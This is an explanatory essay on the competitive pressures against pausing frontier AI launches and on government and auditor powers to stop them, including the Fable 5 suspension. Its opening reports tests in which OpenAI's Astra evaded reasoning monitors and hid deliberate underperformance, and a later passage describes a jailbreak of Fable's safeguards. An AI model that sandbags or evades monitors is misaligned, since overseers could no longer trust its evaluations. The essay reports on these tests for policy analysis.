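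OpenAI admitted on the day of the release that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that in some tests the model could evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. When testers asked Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases on one test and none on another. OpenAI concluded in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch the model reliably if it tried this in secret. This also matters for the rating, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass a test it ought to fail.

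The monitor that watches customers' agents runs alongside the model without approving each action in advance, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, because it can't link one request to the next. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that finding no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

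OpenAI's leaders knew about most of these weaknesses and judged that the model's good behaviour, restricted access and the other safeguards together outweighed them. As far as the public record shows, they decided on the merits and had the authority to do so, and the framework sets no numerical limit that they could have violated.

The question of the halt is different because documents could settle it. OpenAI would need to release the date it adopted a standard for Critical models and a list of the Astra training it allowed between 7 August and that date. If it adopted the standard before any of that training, it followed its rule. Otherwise, it matters whether the Safety Advisory Group had agreed to let the training continue or only heard about it later.

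## Why competition and money defeat a stop

A full halt in training leaves expensive staff and computers idle while rivals keep working. OpenAI avoided part of this cost in August 2026 by letting some of Astra's training continue. Every developer faces the same pressure, and it can lead even careful people to launch a model they should hold back, because the company pays for a delay while most of the benefit goes to others.

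### Who pays for waiting

Suppose a company could spend two more months testing a model before launch. (The numbers here are invented.) The delay would cost it $300 million in lost sales and would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster happened, the company would bear 5% of the harm, mostly through lawsuits, and other people would bear the rest.

On average, waiting prevents 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion of harm, and the company's share of that is $50 million. Waiting would cost the company $300 million, so it launches, even though society would be at least $700 million better off if it waited. If $260 million of the lost sales would go to competitors, the cost to society is closer to $40 million, which makes the case for waiting stronger.

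A stricter liability law could in principle make the company bear 30% of the harm, the share at which it would break even, but a company can't pay more than it has. If it has $20 billion, it can bear at most 20% of this disaster, so waiting saves it at most $200 million even if it is liable for everything. Victims also have to prove that the model contributed to their loss. If they succeed only half the time, the company would have to pay 60% of the harm when they do, to bear 30% on average. Compulsory insurance might work better, since the insurer would charge for the risk before the launch.

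Protecting its reputation gives the company another reason to wait, but probably not a strong enough one here. If a disaster would also drive away $10 billion of future business, waiting is worth another $100 million to the company, or $150 million in total. The lost business would have to reach $25 billion to close the gap. Some customers might stop trusting AI altogether, which would also hurt competitors, but the company has no financial reason to care about its competitors' losses.

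If the company is worth $1 trillion, a 0.025% rise in its share price when it announces the delay would make up the missing $250 million. However, a share price mostly reflects the sales and lawsuits that investors expect, so adding the rise to those would count the same money twice. The share price also matters separately because executives own shares and companies pay staff with them.

The $300 million comes from a sales forecast, while the one percentage point is somebody's guess. In a meeting about a launch date, people will find the guess much easier to dispute.

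### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

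A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*). If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). (In every case, *s* stops at 1.)

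If everyone knows everything, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level *s* by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and no further. This level can be very low when the top two teams are close.

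The table gives the average chance of disaster from these formulas for μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals increase the danger in this model, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that more information does too. When enmity is low, however, moving from private to shared knowledge can reduce the danger. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, compared with 42% if they know each other's. An extra team can also help when enmity is low, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more safety precautions.

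In the model, teams cut safety even though they suffer the full harm of a disaster, because losing the race is also bad for them. So the 5% share in the earlier example isn't the only problem.

Its percentages aren't forecasts, though. Real companies sell competing products at the same time, and the one that launches second often does well. They also compete repeatedly, so a company can respond to a rival's restraint or recklessness next time. Customers may pay more for a safer product, and some safety work makes a model more useful. Real developers also don't know their own *s*. The model is most relevant if one developer could gain a decisive lead, for example by using AI to improve AI faster than anyone else can.

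### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Companies that want to lower their standards often appeal to marginal risk, the risk their own release adds to what rivals have already caused. They argue, roughly, that lowering their standards is acceptable because a rival will release a comparable model anyway, so their own release would add little harm, and because they would lose influence over how the industry develops if they waited.

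The first premise is a prediction about competitors, who react to what the company does. thezvi argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) leads others to pursue it too. If so, the rival's release is partly a result of the company's own plans and can't fully excuse them. Even if the prediction is correct, the timing matters. If the rival won't release for six months, a company that releases today takes away six months that defenders could have used to repair their systems.

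Whether a second release adds little harm depends on who gets the model and under what conditions. Releasing a copy of a freely available model may add almost none. But if the rival's model is expensive or available only to approved customers, a cheaper one with weaker filters can reach many more criminals. Two models with equally good safeguards may also have different gaps, so an attacker blocked by one may succeed with the other.

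The premise about influence has some support. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because staff and customers prefer companies that have them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that it also works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

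A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical numbers to compare Anthropic continuing with Anthropic stopping alone. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic wins the race and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic were certain to win, stopping would lower the chance by 20 points. If it has only a one in three chance of winning, continuing raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. That gain disappears if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry and lowers every developer's chance by seven points.

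The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. At most they show that the company should release something, which it could do with its usual safeguards. Lowering its safety standards even weakens the point about influence, because a company can't spread a good practice it has just abandoned. And building AI to defend against dangerous rivals doesn't justify rushing regardless of the risk. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

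The argument does the most damage when every company uses it. Suppose five companies have similar models. The first release adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of the $100 billion disaster, and each later one adds 0.05, for a total of one point. Each company takes the other four releases as given and says, correctly, that its own adds only 0.05 points, or $50 million of expected harm. The five estimates add up to $250 million, which is $750 million less than the $1 billion of expected harm that the five releases cause together.

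Even a company that cared about all the harm might launch in this case, since waiting while its rivals launched would lose it $300 million and prevent $50 million of harm. If all five waited, and each lost only the $40 million that wouldn't have gone to rivals, they would lose $200 million in total and prevent $1 billion of harm.

### What OpenAI's clause allows

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a marginal-risk clause that deals with part of this problem. The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical ability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has promised. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

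- It assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would partly work. If every company had the same clause and measured safeguards the same way, none could let its safeguards fall below those of the least careful developer. But they could all drop to just above that level, so one reckless company could lower the standard for everyone. Measuring safeguards differently could make this worse. If one company had better filters and another had better checks on its customers, each might honestly believe it was the more protective, and each could then relax its safeguards in response to the other.

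The first condition is weaker than it looks, because a company applying it can repeat the five companies' mistake. After a rival releases a dangerous model, almost any single adjustment seems to add little to the overall risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' models in an ordinary launch, as part of the baseline risk. The framework attaches none of the clause's three conditions to that judgement, so a rival's release could make a launch easier to approve without any public announcement. OpenAI could apply the same conditions to this judgement in its planned rewrite of the framework.

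### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, for reasons close to the marginal-risk argument. Version 3.0 of its policy no longer committed the company to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone and that promises by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

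This reasoning is strongest against a long pause by a single company, which could lose its customers and its best researchers, and weaker against a pause of a few weeks. It also makes any remaining promise to pause depend on a lead that Anthropic will rarely have, since, by Amodei's account, American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, so the promise applies mainly when Anthropic least needs one to make it pause.

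Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic made a pledge to slow down that depended on its rivals doing the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

A defender could point out that a promise the company would break under pressure is worse than none, because regulators and customers might rely on it. But the old pledge also gave staff a written rule to cite against their managers, and it let outsiders say plainly that Anthropic had broken its word. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run without a rule that required it to and without waiting for its rivals. So Anthropic might still stop after dropping the pledge, but a stop would now depend more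 on what its leaders thought at the time.

### What investors did

Investors do not always punish caution. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports. Its stock-market listing earlier that month, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest in history, had raised $81.3 billion.

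It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the delay. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, the index company, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces funds that track them to buy the shares. Rumours had also spread over the weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The October prospectus had already disclosed the delay and warned that safety measures could reduce revenue, so investors who read it knew about both before they could buy shares. The essay mostly added the length of the delay and the company's other plans.

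The rise in the share price counts against the idea that announcing a short delay must sink a company's shares. Investors may think that a theft of the weights would be far more expensive than six weeks without a training run, or that a reputation for care attracts business customers. They may also have noticed that the delay would not take any product off sale. A delay that withdrew the company's best-selling model would test the idea much better.

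### Shared limits on capability

Companies feel pressure to launch because their rivals don't wait, so one remedy is for all of them to stop at the same point. In September, Pachocki said that OpenAI and its rivals might need to slow down when they could no longer confidently show that their systems were safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting.

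On 22 November, Pachocki made a more definite proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit on development, based on perplexity and other measures, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but can't predict what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about two and a half equally likely options, and a score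 of 0.69 would be equivalent to choosing between about two.

Unlike tests for particular dangers, a limit of this kind can apply before anyone knows what the next danger is. But Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to a task that anyone cares about. It misses improvements from outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, near which small reductions may mean large gains in ability.

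A fifth problem is that OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code. Third parties can't verify them, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. The companies would need a shared text that none of their models had seen in training, and someone trustworthy to run the test.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing it despite the real disadvantage to itself. It also quotes someone at METR who considered perplexity better than a limit on computing power alone, because developers are learning to get more from the same computers. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In the race model, such knowledge can make rivals cut safety, so publication is most likely to help if an agreement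 follows fairly soon.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, but that superintelligence's capabilities relative to people should be limited. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, Anews reports. OpenAI cited its own September pause as a reason for common standards, because it had taken on a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies had comparable rules.

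OpenAI's proposal for a limit leaves open how it would be enforced and what role governments would play. It would also set back the company with the most advanced models more than any other, because whoever reaches the limit first has to wait while slower rivals catch up. That company therefore has the strongest reason to argue for a later limit or to say that it has met the milestone. OpenAI deserves some credit for proposing a limit while it was close to the lead.

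Employees have also pressed for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Their support could matter because AI companies compete for a fairly small number of researchers. If many of them refused to join companies that rejected a shared limit, those companies would find it harder to hire.

### Pausing together

Even with a shared limit, companies may need to stop suddenly when somebody discovers a new danger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a procedure for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. The companies then study the danger, add precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement between developers,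 a single auditor for all developers, and a legal requirement.

The invented numbers from the start of this section show why such a pause is attractive but unstable. Suppose two companies each choose whether to launch or wait. Each launch adds one percentage point of risk, and each company bears 5% of the harm from its own launch. If only one waits, it loses $260 million in sales to the other. The table compares one company's result in each case with its result if both launch.

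| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Gains $10 million | Loses $250 million |
| Company launches | Gains $260 million | No change |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to a joint launch. But each can make another $250 million by launching while the other waits, and both know this. A large enough penalty would fix the problem. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. Either company could also punish a breach by immediately ending its own pause, but this works only if it finds out about the breach quickly.

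Antitrust law complicates any joint promise by competitors to hold back products. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and such a promise looks a lot like an agreement to restrict supply. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

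Companies have some legal options. Each can announce a pause and hope that others follow, provided they haven't agreed on it privately. They can also jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all. An agreement on how to test models is probably less legally risky than one on when to sell them, especially if an independent body writes the standard. But the legal uncertainty gives a reluctant company a respectable reason to refuse, and a joint pause that first requires months of legal advice will come too late for a sudden danger.

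Verification is difficult even between companies that want to cooperate. An evaluator inside a company could probably spot a large pretraining run, but smaller experiments are harder to see. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and that Amodei expected this to recover some of the lost time. Two companies could therefore keep to a pause in pretraining and still end it with better methods. An evaluator who worked at both could confirm to each that the other had kept its word, without revealing trade secrets.

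As far as is known, no such evaluator works at the leading Chinese developers, and people who favour a slowdown disagree most about how to deal with China. Amodei rejects a general pause and mainly proposes slowing American development by law while holding talks with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would restart development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

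Lifland's plan depends on the early pause making an agreement more likely, and there is little direct evidence either way. An American pause could persuade China's leaders that the danger is real, or they could treat it as a chance to catch up. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a body would face the same problem as two companies in a joint pause, and states can also refuse to let inspectors in.

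## What governments and outside bodies can stop

A national government can stop an AI launch. In June 2026 the United States stopped the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which went offline worldwide three days after its release. No international body can yet order AI developers to slow down. The legal powers of governments and other outside bodies vary widely.

A regulator may have the power to block a model before its release or to withdraw it afterward. China has a version of the power to block. Since 2023, companies there have had to register chatbots that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public, although the authorities mainly check for forbidden content. Italy's data protection authority acted after ChatGPT had launched. In 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

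A regulator that can only demand information gets documents, incident reports or access for tests, but must rely on others to act on them. Other public bodies and politicians have influence but no legal force. The UK's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI had no duty to reply when US Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra "should be removed from public use NOW" if the company couldn't guarantee its safety, a statement reported in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

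### The European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can launch a general-purpose model without the European Commission's approval. It must notify the Commission if the model may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

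The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under Article 93 it may then "request" that the developer reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

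The EU's Code of Practice leaves the go/no-go decision to the company. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must set criteria in advance for when a systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and apply them to each model. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include withholding the model, and then assess the risks again. It must also justify its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

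The Commission can therefore compare a company's reasoning with its own tests, which most outsiders can't do. But the Code doesn't require the company to wait for the Commission to finish reading, so an open-weight model could be on thousands of computers before the Commission objects.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly lets the state demand information from AI developers. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

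California's SB 53 gives no one the power to halt a launch. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The law gives some force to a developer's promise, in its own framework, to halt, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

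New York came closer to being able to block a launch. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped that ban and follows California's SB 53 fairly closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

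### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

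The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an unsigned draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for releasing a model. Ten days later, the government required Anthropic to get a licence under a different law.

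### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations defending their networks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable launch several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

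Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials on a call about something else (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

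On 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they didn't describe. Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

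Amazon raised the alarm, but none of these accounts shows that it asked for a ban. Some officials already wanted one. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

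Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He may have meant evaluations from before the call, but if he meant an evaluation of Amazon's finding, the government had about a day to do it. Kessler also said that no other department had reviewed the order, because the law didn't require it.

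### What Amazon had found

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

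Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, removing Fable took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

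A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's manner. The officials had reason to worry, because a bypass found within days may be the first of many, and nobody could determine the extent of this one in an afternoon.

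The evidence supported a narrower stop. When its filters blocked a request, Anthropic could already redirect it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government could have asked the company to redirect every cybersecurity request for a week while both sides studied the report. People using Fable for other purposes would have kept access to it.

### The law behind the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, without public notice, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered every foreign national. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

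The main legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that access gives away some of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on a large number of Fable's answers. According to the Harvard article, this argument would probably fail because the department's rules don't count potential access alone as a release.

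Lawfare called the order at least "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". One company sued on 23 June, and a week later the government withdrew the controls.

Export controls can work on a hosted model because its provider can cut off access, which Anthropic did in less than five hours. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good argument about open weights.

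### What ended the suspension

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the model had to be offline for 18 days.

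Anthropic also committed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

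One useful result was a proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily people can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two, because it was a fairly ordinary request. If officials had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could have discussed the technique's score with Anthropic rather than argued about the company's attitude.

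### The review of GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable was offline, the government also restricted OpenAI's next launch. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

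OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models in the series, to about 20 partners. The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Quartz (2026) reports that the public release followed on 9 July.

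OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and no published order required it. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models after resisting a similar request. Kessler openly made the connection when a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, replying that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

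The review of Sol was the better of the two stops. It came before the public had the model, so no customer lost a product, and those with technical questions put them to people who could answer. The public still doesn't know what CAISI tested, what concerns it raised or what OpenAI changed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary and has no legal force. A company's board could use its new committee to stop a launch, but the accord gives the government no right to stop one.

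The table places each of these arrangements by the power it gives to outsiders.

| Arrangement | Block a release beforehand | Withdraw a model afterwards | Demand information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No approval needed | Yes, with fines for refusal | Documents, and access to test the model |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Safety frameworks, launch reports and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
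| US export controls | Possibly, by requiring a licence | In effect, as with Fable, though on disputed authority | Only in negotiations over a licence |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | No | No | Only what companies choose to provide |

In the United States, then, the only legal power that anyone has used to stop a frontier model comes from a law about exports.

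### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor examines a company's documents and tests from time to time, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company accept a permanent team of embedded evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows its own safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and would report incidents.

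An evaluator like this can find out more than a regulator who reads reports, but has no power to stop anything. thezvi worries that audits will have no "teeth", since a company can satisfy the wording of a requirement while revealing little. The law could give an evaluator's findings some force by requiring evaluators to report severe dangers to an official who can act on them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have the government license private auditors called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the bill doesn't require anyone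 to decide before a launch whether to block it.

He also warns that auditors could become rubber stamps, because the companies they audit would pay them. The danger is greater if a company can consult several auditors and use whichever report it likes best. If three auditors judge independently and each has a 0.2 probability of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one clears it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor or by making companies disclose every auditor they consulted.

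Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges that people with financial or personal ties to Anthropic would end up running the oversight that Amodei wants. The field is small, and many of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models have worked for the developers or taken funding from the same donors. The allegation doesn't show that the oversight is a bad idea, but any law on auditors should make them declare such ties and bar them from auditing companies in which they have a stake.

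### Should launches need approval?

Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous AI. On 10 June, two days before the Fable order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His November proposals go further and would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the model. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Companies would remain liable for harm even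 if they had complied.

Sexton's version focuses on release. Before each frontier launch, an agency or a licensed auditor would have to decide whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block a release would have a time limit and be reversible where possible.

The best argument for mandatory approval is that it makes rivals wait too, which a company can't do by delaying its own launch. If every developer needs approval, none can gain by skipping the tests. This works only for developers the law reaches, so it does less to restrain a Chinese company that publishes its model weights abroad.

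Critics worry about delay, and Sexton concedes that agencies like the Food and Drug Administration can take years while frontier models appear every few months. Sol was released 13 days after its preview, which suggests that a review can be much quicker, although officials had seen the model before the preview began. A statutory deadline would have the same weakness as a deadline for a veto inside a company. An overworked agency will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and hold up safe ones if it counts as refusal.

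CAISI's ability to review AI models depends heavily on whether it has enough money and skilled staff. Its budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. If it spent its whole budget on reviewing 20 models a year (a hypothetical number), it would have $750,000 for each model now and $5 million with a budget of $100 million. It would also have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

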